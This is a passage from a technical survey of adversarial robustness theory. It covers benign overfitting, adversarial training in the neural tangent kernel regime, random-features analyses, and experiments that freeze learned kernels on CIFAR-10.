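The number of training points near each input probably explains the difference. With 400 points in one dimension, about 80 lie within 0.1 of a typical input, so their errors largely cancel. In five dimensions, the added noise typically moves the input by about 0.22, but only about one training point lies within that distance, so smoothing has almost no independent errors to average.

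An ordinary network on real data showed a clearer benefit from early stopping. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 examples to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its median standard error rose 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. At $r = 0.1$, with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its median adversarial error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The best stopping point was epoch 30 without an attack and epoch 20 with one. The difference is compatible with the theorem that the same stopping time works for both, because the theorem ignores constant factors. With seven input variables, adversarial error rose less relative to standard error.

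### Benign overfitting in high dimensions

Small changes to an image almost never turn it into another training image, so the results above do not directly explain why image models are fragile. In high dimensions, fitting noise can cause fragility in another way, even when the perturbed input stays far from every training point.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied this first in linear regression. For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, they show that adversarial risk is always between one and two times

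$$\text{standard risk} + r^2\|w\|^2.$$

Benign overfitting requires many low-variance input directions, which the model can use to fit the noise. Suppose there are $D$ such directions, with $D$ much larger than $n$, and their total variance is $T$. The training inputs are then almost perpendicular to each other in these directions, and fitting the noise takes weights with a squared length of about $n\nu^2/T$. This adds only $n\nu^2/D$ to the standard risk because a typical test input varies so little in each direction. An attacker, however, can change the input entirely in the direction of the weights.

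With $n = 1{,}000$, noise of variance 1, and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001 each, fitting the noise adds only 0.01 to the standard risk. But the weights have length 10, so an attack with $r = 0.1$ can move the prediction by 1. Typical inputs have length about 3.2 in these directions, so the attack changes them by about 3%.

Hao and Zhang proved that, under general conditions for benign overfitting and with enough noise, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolant tends to zero while its adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed attack radius. Without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights, so their norm cannot be larger than that of the true weights, and the adversarial risk does not grow in this way.

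They also considered ridge regression, which has a similar effect to early stopping. Under further conditions, no penalty strength gives both a bounded adversarial risk and a standard risk that falls as fast as the interpolant's. They describe this as a trade-off that ridge regression cannot resolve, but the theorem still allows a ridge model to be robust and have a standard risk that tends to zero more slowly than the interpolant's. In the fixed-dimensional setting, by contrast, early stopping attains the best rate both with and without an attack.

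Hao and Zhang extended the main result to the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network. Their model keeps the network's function at initialization, but they scale the output so that this function's input gradient has a length of only about 0.7. The growing adversarial risk must therefore come from fitting noise, unlike in Wang and colleagues' theorem about lazy networks. The extension requires an input dimension much larger than the number of training points, and a width much larger than the square of that dimension. In their example, the input dimension is the square of the number of training points, so 1,000 points would need million-dimensional inputs. Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model.

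### Harm without noise

Exact fitting can slightly reduce robustness even when the labels contain no noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* for linear regression with standard Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio of $d$ to $n$. Their attacker may change the input only in directions that leave the true value unchanged, as in Vilucchio and colleagues' consistent attacks.

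The fitted weights can be too short in the direction of the true weights, and they can have a component perpendicular to that direction. Without an attack, these two errors count equally. Under attack, the perpendicular error counts more because the attack exploits only that component. Increasing the ridge penalty at first reduces the perpendicular component faster than it increases the other error, so some penalty improves robustness even though it makes ordinary predictions worse.

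For true weights of length 1, $d = 2n$ and $r = 0.4$, Donhauser and colleagues' formula gives the interpolant a robust risk of 0.766. The best penalty lowers this to about 0.746 but raises the standard risk from 0.50 to 0.52. At $d = 8n$, the interpolant's robust risk is 1.09, worse than the risk of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. These losses are much smaller than the unbounded growth Hao and Zhang found with noise, so the two papers are compatible.

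Donhauser and colleagues also found that stopping early improved the robust accuracy of shallow networks on two MNIST digits, after they had removed likely label noise from the data. But their proof uses an explicit formula for the best attack on a linear model, and they note that it does not extend directly to nonlinear models.

### What remains unproved when the dimension grows

The constants in Hou and colleagues' theorems depend on $d$, so the theorems do not establish that an early-stopped NTK model attains the best adversarial risk when $d$ grows with $n$. Hao and Zhang's theorem covers interpolation when $d$ is much larger than $n$, so it does not apply to datasets such as MNIST that have far more training images than pixels per image.

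*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that, for bounded kernels, the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits the labels exactly, never converges to the true function in certain norms slightly stronger than mean squared error. These norms can detect rapid variation that mean squared error misses, so the result is some evidence that exact fitting causes problems. But the norms average over inputs, so the result alone does not determine how far an attacker can move a prediction.

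## What does adversarial training do in the kernel regime?

Adversarial training attacks the training inputs at every step and fits the model to the attacked versions, whereas the models in the previous section were trained on unmodified inputs. Researchers have proved that, in the kernel regime, adversarial training gives a wide enough network low robust training error (error on attacked training inputs). They have proved much less about robust test error (error on attacked new inputs). Robust test error can rise while robust training error keeps falling, and adding parameters can increase it.

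### Convergence on the training set

The first proof came from Gao and colleagues in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Let $L_t(W)$ be the loss of a network with weights $W$ on the attacked inputs from step $t$. Let $L_*(W)$ be its loss when every training input undergoes the worst allowed change. The attack depends on the current weights $W_t$, so the loss function changes at every step, as in online learning. Near initialization the network is almost linear in its weights, which makes each $L_t$ almost convex. A standard bound for gradient descent then applies to any fixed weights $W_*$ nearby:

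$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_t(W_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_t(W_*) + \tau \;\le\; L_*(W_*) + \tau.$$

The second inequality holds because no attack can raise the loss at $W_*$ above its worst case. The error τ shrinks with more steps and greater width.

For deep ReLU networks, the proof needs an extra step that moves the weights back whenever they leave a region around initialization. If each weight matrix may move by $R/\sqrt m$ and the network has $H$ trained layers, the width must be at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$. Doubling the number of layers multiplies this by 65,536, so the bound is not useful for choosing widths in practice. The proof for two-layer networks with a smooth activation doesn't need this step, and a width of order $R^4/\tau^2$ is enough.

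The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, and it applies to the best training step, which may not be the last. A network trained against PGD will resist PGD on its training set, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

The guarantee is also weak unless $L_*(W_*)$ is small. Gao and colleagues ensure this by assuming that some function in the NTK's function space stays close to the correct label under every allowed change to every training input. Such a function often exists but may require an enormously wide network, as explained in an earlier section. Gao and colleagues' two-layer network outputs zero for every input at initialization, so Wang and colleagues' theorem about lazy networks does not cover it.

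Zhang and colleagues replaced the assumption with a condition on the data. Suppose the training inputs have length 1 and are at least a distance $\Delta$ apart, and the attack radius is $r$. An attacked version of $x_i$ has an inner product with $x_i$ of at least $1 - r^2/2$, and with any other training input of at most $1-(\Delta-r)^2/2$. The gap between these values is $\gamma/2$, where

$$\gamma = \Delta(\Delta - 2r).$$

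A function of the form $\sum_i y_i\,q(x_i^\top x)$ therefore fits every attacked input if $q$ rises from about 0 to about 1 within the gap. Zhang and colleagues use a polynomial for $q$, and a ReLU network near initialization can then approximate the function with width that is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$. By contrast, the explicit width bound from Gao and colleagues, for squared ReLU networks, has an exponent proportional to $d$.

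Whether this is a practical improvement depends on the separation $\Delta$. For random points in high dimensions, $\Delta$ is about 1.22, so at $r = 0.05$ the exponent $1/\gamma$ is about 0.7. If the closest pair is 0.2 apart, the exponent is 50. Zhang and colleagues measured distances among 500 CIFAR-10 images and found few very close pairs. Leaving these out of the training set would raise robust training error only slightly.

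They also removed the projection step for ordinary ReLU networks. They had to show that the network stays close to its linearization at every input simultaneously, because an attack can choose any input in its range. Earlier proofs controlled one fixed input at a time, and extending them to all inputs would have required a width exponential in $d$.

### The capacity that robust fitting needs

Gao and colleagues also argue that robust fitting requires a larger model. They measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A class of four-layer networks with VC dimension of order $n\log n$ can fit any labels on $n$ distinct points. A class that can also keep each label constant within radius $r$ of its point, for every set of $n$ points more than $2r$ apart, must have VC dimension at least of order $nd$.

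The factor $d$ comes from the freedom to choose the training points. For any labelling of a tight cluster of $d+1$ points in general position, a plane separates the positive points from the negative ones. If the cluster is small enough compared with $r$, two balls of radius $r$, one on each side of the plane, can cover the two groups. A classifier that is robust at both centres labels the whole cluster correctly. Two training points therefore determine $d+1$ labels, and $n$ training points determine about $nd/2$.

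The product $nd$ also appears in the universal law of robustness. Here it applies to a class that can fit every well-separated dataset, so a single dataset with a simple pattern may need far less than $nd$. The result concerns only fitting the training set, so extra capacity could still harm robust test error.

### The attack as a flow

In ordinary networks, robust test accuracy often peaks during adversarial training and then declines while robust training loss keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported this pattern, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, tried to explain it with a closed formula for adversarial training over time.

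If $\tilde X_t$ is the set of attacked training inputs at time $t$, the output at any input $x$ follows

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\eta\,\Theta_t(x,\tilde X_t)\big(f_t(\tilde X_t)-Y\big).$$

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) had already derived this equation in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, while studying how to prune networks. The equation is hard to solve because the attacked inputs depend on the network, and because the usual limit on the attack gives the problem a boundary.

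Fu and Wang remove the boundary. In their version, an attacked input starts at $x_i$ and moves continuously in the direction that increases the squared error:

$$\frac{d\tilde x}{ds} = a_i(t)\,\big(f_t(\tilde x)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_x f_t(\tilde x).$$

The flow runs for a fixed time, taken here as 1. The number $a_i(t)$ sets the attack's strength and replaces the radius.

For the linearized network, they make two further simplifications. The attack uses the input gradient of the initial function at $x_i$, and the weight updates use the kernel at the clean inputs, $\Theta(x,X)$. The error at the attacked input then grows exponentially along the flow:

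$$f_t(\tilde x_i)-y_i = g_i(t)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad g_i(t) = e^{a_i(t)\|\nabla_x f_0(x_i)\|^2}.$$

In this model, an attack simply multiplies the training error at each point by a factor of at least 1. Solving for the output gives the ordinary formula with one extra matrix, Ξ:

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

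For a single output, Ξ is diagonal, with entries $\Xi_{ii}(t) = \int_0^t g_i(u)\,du$. Without an attack, every entry equals $t$, so each entry acts as the training time for one training point.

(The formula is exact if the ratios between the $g_i$ stay constant during training. Otherwise the matrices $\Theta(X,X)G(t)$ at different times, where $G(t)$ is the diagonal matrix of the $g_i(t)$, generally do not commute, and integrating them in the exponent does not solve the equation.)

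Ξ depends on the attack only through the gradient of the initial function $f_0$. If $f_0$ is zero, every $g_i$ equals 1, and adversarial training in this model is identical to ordinary training. If $f_0$ is not zero, Ξ is a multiple of the identity when the network is infinitely wide, all inputs have the same length, and all attacks have the same strength. Adversarial training then passes through exactly the same functions as ordinary training, but faster.

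### Why the effect fades

Suppose $\Theta(X,X)$ is half the identity matrix, as in the earlier example of two training points at right angles, with η = 1. An attack triples the error at the first point and leaves the second unchanged. At time 2, training has reduced the first error to 5% of its initial value and the second to 37%. By time 20, both are below 0.01%, so the difference between the points is negligible.

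The same thing happens in general. Fu and Wang prove it for small attacks, under a condition on how their strengths evolve. A shorter argument avoids both the condition and the problem with the formula. Let $e = f_t(X)-Y$ be the vector of clean training errors. Since every $g_i$ is at least 1,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^\top\Theta(X,X)^{-1}e = -2\eta\sum_i g_i(t)\,e_i^2 \;\le\; -2\eta\,\|e\|^2,$$

so the errors tend to zero whatever the strengths of the attacks. Training only ever adds multiples of the $n$ functions $\Theta(\cdot,x_i)$ to $f_0$, and just one combination of these fits all $n$ labels. It is the one that ordinary training finds. Fu and Wang call this return to the ordinary solution "AT degeneration" and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting.

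The conclusion depends heavily on using the kernel at the clean inputs. Fu and Wang justify this with a theorem in which the input dimension and the widths tend to infinity together, over a fixed training time. In that limit, an attack of bounded length is tiny compared with the input, so it hardly changes the kernel, although it can still move the output through the random gradient of $f_0$. At a fixed dimension, training on attacked inputs also adds the functions $\Theta(\cdot,\tilde x_i)$, so the solution can differ.

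### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang turned the formula into an algorithm, Adv-NTK, which chooses the diagonal of Ξ directly:

1. Split 12,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 10,000 for building the kernel predictor and 2,000 for validation.
2. Give Ξ one adjustable entry for each of the 10,000 images and ten classes, 100,000 in all, and start them at zero.
3. Attack a batch of validation images with PGD, then adjust the entries to reduce the squared error on the attacked images.
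4. Repeat with new batches.

The table shows robust test accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The finite networks were trained adversarially on all 12,000 images, and their accuracy was measured at the end of training. The ordinary NTK predictor was fit to the same images without attacks.

| Network | Finite, adversarial training | Ordinary NTK | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, depth 3 | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
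| Fully connected, depth 5 | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, depth 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, depth 3 | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, depth 5 | 11.1% | 1.7% | 23.5% |
| Convolutional, depth 10 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

Adv-NTK is much more robust than the ordinary kernel predictor in every row. Its advantage over finite networks is less convincing. The two finite networks of depth 10 scored exactly 10% in all three runs, the score for always predicting the same class, so their training probably failed. Adv-NTK also did not beat the best checkpoint from adversarial training. Fu and Wang suggest that the nonlinearity of finite networks provides additional robustness. Adversarial training can also change the kernel in these networks.

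These results are weak evidence for the explanation of robust overfitting. Adv-NTK does not require the entries of Ξ to match any attack, so its success shows only that reweighting the training points can make a kernel predictor more robust. The robust accuracy of the fully connected network of depth 3 may have declined from its peak, but it was still 26.9% at the end of training. The ordinary kernel solution had 2.8%, so the network had not returned close to that solution.

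### A different limit in kernel regression

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, also conclude that too much adversarial training is harmful, but in their analysis it leads to a different function. They keep the attack radius and study the minimizer of

$$\frac1n\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\delta)\big)^2 + \lambda\|f\|_K^2,$$

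where $\|f\|_K$ is the kernel norm. For small $r$, the worst squared error at a training point is about $(|y_i-f(x_i)| + r\|\nabla f(x_i)\|)^2$. If $f$ fits every label, the whole objective reduces to

$$\frac{r^2}{n}\sum_i\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_K^2.$$

The outcome depends on the ratio $\lambda/r^2$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than $r^2$ (though still much smaller than $r$), the norm dominates and the minimizer is close to the ordinary interpolant. When $\lambda$ is much smaller than $r^2$, the gradients dominate, and the minimizer fits every label and has a slope of almost zero at every training point.

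A function that fits the training labels and is flat at the training points must be steeper between them. For example, if the training inputs −1 and 1 have labels −1 and +1, a straight line fits both with slope 1. The cubic $(3u-u^3)/2$ also fits both and is flat at each, but its slope at the midpoint is 1.5. Under a small attack, the cubic has lower robust training error than the line, but an attack on a test input near the middle changes its output more.

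For smooth kernels and noiseless labels, Zhang and Li prove that with enough data and too small a penalty, the adversarially trained function's steepest slope is at least 11% greater than the ordinary interpolant's. In two special cases, they prove that a well-chosen penalty makes the adversarially trained function less steep and more accurate than the ordinary one. Their smoothness condition excludes the ReLU NTK because of its kink at identical inputs. The attack must also be very small compared with the distances between training points.

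If a smaller penalty corresponds to longer training, the two accounts give opposite predictions about when the attack matters most. In Fu and Wang's model, it matters most early on and long training removes its effect, whereas in Zhang and Li's it matters most at the end. The predictions differ because Zhang and Li's model can use the kernel's derivatives at the training points to control the slope there, and Fu and Wang's linearized network cannot. Both accounts recommend stopping early.

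Zhang and Li tested early stopping on 50 synthetic training points in three dimensions, using a Gaussian kernel and no penalty. Clean test error fell to 0.136 after 1,000 iterations and rose to 0.151 by 30,000, while the steepest gradient at the test points rose by 24%. The reported gradients are too small for a function this accurate, so only their relative change is informative. They did not measure error under attack, so this is only indirect evidence of robust overfitting.

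On MNIST, Zhang and Li replaced the attack with random noise because noise is easier to compute. For the digits 2 and 7, training with noise gave a clean test error of 0.160 at the best penalty and 0.162 at the smallest, compared with 0.215 for ordinary kernel regression. The theory predicts that the smallest penalty will do worse than ordinary regression, and Zhang and Li suspect that numerical problems explain the mismatch.

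### When more random features hurt

Neither account gives the robust test error. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculated it exactly in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* for a random features model whose ReLU activation is shifted to have mean zero. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and each label is a linear function of the input, with a weight vector of length 1, plus noise of variance $\nu^2$. The number of features $m$, the number of training points $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow in fixed proportion. The analysis covers the model that minimizes the robust training loss for ℓ2 attacks of radius $r$, so the result doesn't depend on training time.

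They show that an attack adds $r$ times the length of the input gradient to the size of the error, and that this length is nearly the same at almost every input. If $g$ is that length and $v^2$ is the clean squared error, their formula for robust test error is equivalent to

$$v^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;r\,g\,v + r^2g^2.$$

The values of $v$ and $g$ come from an optimization problem in five variables, which a computer solves quickly. Simulations with $d = 100$ and $n = 300$ closely matched the theory.

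With almost no attack, test error follows a double descent curve, peaking when the number of features $m$ equals the number of training points $n$ and reaching its lowest value with infinitely many features. With an attack, adding features can increase robust test error. At $n = 3d$ and without label noise, robust test error for $r$ up to 0.5 is lowest at a finite number of features above $n$, then rises. With more data per dimension, the best model can have fewer features than training points. For $r = 0.1$ and $n = 100d$, at one of the noise levels tested, robust test error rises over the entire range as features are added.

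For $r$ of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model does worse at every width than a model that always predicts zero. Part of the reason is that the attack is strong enough to change the true function's output by 1, which is that function's standard deviation. With noise variance 0.5 and $r = 1$, even the true function has a robust test error of 2.63 by the formula above, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero. The trained model could also predict zero, but it does worse because it fits the attacked training set too closely.

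This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' capacity result, because a larger model can fit attacked training inputs better and still make larger errors on attacked test inputs. It differs from Bombari and colleagues' theorem for ordinary training, in which extra random features fail to remove sensitivity but need not increase it. However, the setting is narrow because the model can learn only linear functions. For prediction, each feature in this limit behaves like half of a linear projection of the input, plus independent noise.

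### Attacking the features instead

The worst change to an input is hard to compute for a nonlinear kernel model. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the problem by attacking the kernel's features. A kernel model is linear in a feature vector $\phi(x)$, possibly of infinite length, with $K(x,x') = \langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$. If the attacker may add any vector $h$ of length at most δ to $\phi(x)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the worst case exactly:

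$$\max_{\|h\|\le\delta}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+h\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y-f(x)| + \delta\|f\|_K\big)^2.$$

This has the same form as Zhang and Li's approximation, with the global norm $\|f\|_K$ in place of the local slope. The training problem is now convex, and one can solve it by repeating ordinary kernel ridge regression. Each round gives training point $i$ the weight $1+\delta\|f\|_K/|y_i-f(x_i)|$ and sets the ridge penalty to

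$$\lambda = \delta^2 + \frac{\delta}{\|f\|_K}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|y_i-f(x_i)|.$$

Noisier labels leave larger errors, which automatically raise the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for common kernels, setting δ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ gives a good bound on clean error even when the noise level is unknown.

In input space, the method protects against every change from $x$ to $x'$ for which

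$$K(x,x) - 2K(x,x') + K(x',x') \le \delta^2,$$

since such a change moves the feature vector by at most δ. The prediction then moves by at most $\delta\|f\|_K$, at test inputs as well as training inputs. The bound may be loose, because most feature changes do not correspond to any real input.

How large a change this covers depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2}$, δ = 0.1 covers changes of length up to about 0.07. For the rougher exponential kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$, it covers only 0.005. (The paper's table has δ where its definition of distance implies δ², which overstates both radii when δ is below 1.)

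Ribeiro and colleagues mention the NTK only as a future extension, but the calculation is short for the two-layer ReLU kernel with trained hidden weights. Rotating an input of length 1 by a small angle φ moves its feature vector by about $\sqrt{\varphi/\pi}$, so δ = 0.1 covers rotations of up to about 0.03 radians. Halving δ reduces the largest covered angle to roughly a quarter.

They tested the method on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table gives $R^2$ on test data, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse.

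| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input attack, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training against feature attacks improved robust test performance considerably, though the larger δ substantially reduced accuracy on clean data. Training against input attacks hardly improved on ridge regression, even under the type of attack used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-attack problem is easier to optimize. If so, the input-attack models may not have reached a low robust training error, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well an exact solution to the input-attack problem would perform.

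## How does the tangent kernel change when real networks are trained?

Most of the theory in the previous section assumes that the kernel barely changes during adversarial training. In networks of ordinary width it changes a great deal, mostly in the first few epochs. Two 2022 papers, one by Tsilivis and Kempe and the other by Loo and colleagues, measured this change and found that adversarial training produces a different kernel from ordinary training. Loo and colleagues also argued that a learned kernel can make a classifier robust even if the classifier itself is never trained on attacked images. However, their evidence depends on an attack that may work poorly on the models they built.

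### How to track a kernel

Computing the empirical NTK for a whole training set is too expensive, so researchers compute it on a few hundred images after each epoch. A network with $C$ classes has a separate kernel for each pair of outputs. Loo and colleagues average the $C$ kernels that pair an output with itself, which gives one $n \times n$ matrix Θ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$. They and Tsilivis and Kempe use these measures:

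- **Kernel distance** is one minus the cosine similarity of two kernel matrices, $1 - \mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_1^\top\Theta_2)/(\|\Theta_1\|_F\|\Theta_2\|_F)$. It ignores overall size, so it measures how far the kernel has rotated.
- **The norm** $\|\Theta\|_F$ measures overall size.
- **Top-eigenvalue share** is $\sum_{i\le 20}\lambda_i^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, here for the top 20 eigenvalues.
- **Effective rank** is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$ with $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$. It is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and $n$ if all are equal.
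- **Class specialization** compares each class's own kernel with the other classes' kernels. It takes the cosine similarity between a kernel and the matrix that marks which pairs of images both belong to the class, then divides by the average similarity over all the kernels. A mean of 1 indicates no specialization, and the maximum is $C$.

In the earlier example of two training points with similarity $k$, raising $k$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the effective rank from 2 to about 1.2. The kernel distance is 0.26, which corresponds to a 42-degree rotation.

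### A faster change under adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training against 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both kernels rotated quickly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training, the kernel rotated further from its starting point but stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under ordinary training, it kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger. A smaller network trained on MNIST behaved similarly.

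Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust model should treat two inputs as similar less readily, which would explain why its kernel has a smaller norm. But the norm can also grow without any change in robustness. In a ReLU network with seven layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by 1.5 multiplies the kernel by $1.5^{12}$, or about 130, and leaves every predicted class unchanged. Their ordinary training used no weight decay, so it may have let the weights grow more than adversarial training did.

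The top 20 eigenvalues also held a larger share of the kernel under adversarial training, and their eigenvectors rotated substantially. Since robust features of the fixed kernel tend to have large eigenvalues, Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both changes the robust features and gives them more weight. They measured the robustness of individual features only for fixed kernels, so this conclusion about the adversarially trained kernel is an inference.

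If the kernel stops changing, the rest of training should be nearly linear in the weights. To test this, Tsilivis and Kempe replaced the CIFAR-10 network with its linearization at the start, after 25 epochs or after 50, and continued adversarial training with attacks on the linearized model. Training stagnated compared with training of the full network, though it did not collapse. The earlier they linearized, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. The small changes that remain after the kernel seems to settle may therefore still matter for robustness.

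Loo and colleagues tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, computing it on 500 training images. Under both ordinary training and adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs. In a further run, they switched from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 50. The kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start, so the ordinary kernel was closer to the adversarial one than to the initial one. The adversarial kernel had lower class specialization, which suggests that its features are more widely shared between classes.

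It also had a higher effective rank than the ordinary kernel, which seems to conflict with Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that adversarial training concentrates the kernel on its top eigenvalues. Both can be true because the top-eigenvalue share is computed from squared eigenvalues, so a long tail of small ones barely affects it. For example, if 40 of 500 eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, the top 20 have a 50% share and the effective rank is 40. If 20 equal 1 and the other 480 equal 0.1, the share rises to 81% and the effective rank to about 345. The two papers also used different networks and attack budgets.

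### Freezing the learned kernel

Loo and colleagues then separated the effect of the kernel from the effect of the earlier training. They trained a ResNet-18 for $t$ epochs, froze the kernel by linearizing the network at its current weights $\theta_t$, and trained the linearized model for another 100 epochs. They used two versions of it:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_t) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)^\top(\theta-\theta_t), \qquad f_{\text{cen}}(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)^\top(\theta-\theta_t).$$

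The linearized version keeps the network's learned predictions. The centred version drops them and starts from zero, so the first $t$ epochs can affect it only through the kernel. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for centred models, with robust accuracy measured under PGD at ε = 4/255 and averaged over three runs.

| Frozen kernel | Trained on clean images: clean, robust | Trained on attacked images: clean, robust |
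|---|---|---|
| At initialization | 34.1%, 0.0% | 10.5%, 6.3% |
| After ordinary training | 85.1%, 41.4 ± 9.8% | 84.9%, 76.1 ± 1.9% |
| After adversarial training | 79.7%, 55.5 ± 1.8% | 81.2%, 57.5 ± 1.6% |

The adversarially trained network reached 81.6% clean and 51.8 ± 0.8% robust accuracy. A centred model using its kernel was almost four points more robust, even though the model was trained only on clean images. Using the kernel from about epoch 10 of adversarial training increased robust accuracy further, to 62.1%. On CIFAR-100, the final adversarial kernel gave 27.4% robust accuracy, compared with 24.4% for the network.

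More surprisingly, a centred model using the final kernel of an ordinarily trained network had 41.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14.2% on CIFAR-100, although the network itself had almost none. The linearized model, which keeps the network's earlier output, had little or no robustness.

The results were similar at ε = 8/255. The centred model on the adversarial kernel reached 49.2%, compared with 35.8% for the network at the end of adversarial training, and the ordinary kernel gave 32.3 ± 8.4%. Robust overfitting had lowered the network's accuracy by then, so the gain over its best epoch would be smaller.

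### How a robust kernel could belong to a fragile network

Loo and colleagues explain the gap by the order in which the network learns. Integrating the equation for the output under squared error gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \eta\int_0^T \Theta_t(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big)\,dt.$$

The final network is therefore a sum of contributions from every kernel it had during training, each weighted by the training error at the time. (For cross-entropy, predicted probabilities replace $f_t(X)$.) The early kernels are not robust, but they get the most weight because the errors are largest then. The kernel becomes robust only after the network has fitted its training data. If the errors halve every three epochs and the kernel's size stays constant, everything after epoch 30 contributes only about 0.1% of the total.

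They found some support for this by measuring how much the linearized model adds to the network's existing output. The addition was relatively large when they linearized after 10 to 15 epochs and very small by epoch 30.

They also tested whether attacks on the frozen-kernel models transfer to the fully trained network. Their score is 0 if the transferred attacks do no damage and 1 if they lower accuracy as much as direct attacks on the network. Attacks on linearized models transferred about as well as attacks on the network at the same epoch, but attacks on centred models were much less effective. With ordinary training, the transfer score for centred models rose sharply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined, which suggests that the final network shares more weaknesses with earlier kernels than with its final kernel.

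Attacks computed from the initial kernel did not transfer at all. Loo and colleagues conclude that analyses of the initial NTK may not describe adversarial examples in practical networks. Tsilivis and Kempe's transfer experiment succeeded, but their networks were in the kernel regime, so the two results are consistent.

### Could weak attacks inflate these figures?

Loo and colleagues used only ℓ∞ PGD and acknowledge that it is "unproven against networks under centered or linearized dynamics". There is a specific reason to worry about ReLU networks such as ResNet-18. Suppose training moves each hidden weight vector $a_j$ of a two-layer network by $\Delta_j$. The centred model is then

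$$f_{\text{cen}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j b_j\,\mathbf 1\{a_j^\top x > 0\}\,\Delta_j^\top x.$$

Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, which is continuous in its input, this function jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. PGD finds its direction by automatic differentiation, which treats each neuron's on/off indicator as constant and so ignores the jumps.

In the earlier example with two training points, the full gradient was (1.05, −1.04). The direct effect of changing the coordinates contributed (0.83, −0.67), and rotating the input contributed the rest. In a finite network, the rotation effect is the combined effect of the jumps. Automatic differentiation would return only the direct part and underestimate the effect of an ℓ∞ step by 28%. The signs are still right in this example, so FGSM would choose the best direction, but in an image with thousands of pixels, many signs could be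 wrong.

One of Loo and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. They adversarially trained a network for 10 epochs, subtracted its output, and then continued training on clean images, either with the kernel frozen or with ordinary gradient descent at a very low learning rate. The model trained by ordinary gradient descent is the difference between two ordinary networks, so it is continuous and its gradient accounts for neurons that switch on or off.

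| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Kernel distance from epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network at epoch 10 | 78.3% | 48.7% | – |
| Centred, frozen kernel | 81.7% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Centred, learning rate 0.0001 | 82.1% | 45.0% | 0.014 |
| Centred, learning rate 0.01 | 82.2% | 44.4% | 0.029 |

Loo and colleagues conclude that the full gain in robustness requires a frozen kernel. But a kernel distance of 0.014 is small, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The 17-point difference in robust accuracy could instead arise because PGD works properly on the continuous model and poorly on the frozen one. Testing the frozen model with attacks made for the continuous one would help distinguish the two explanations.

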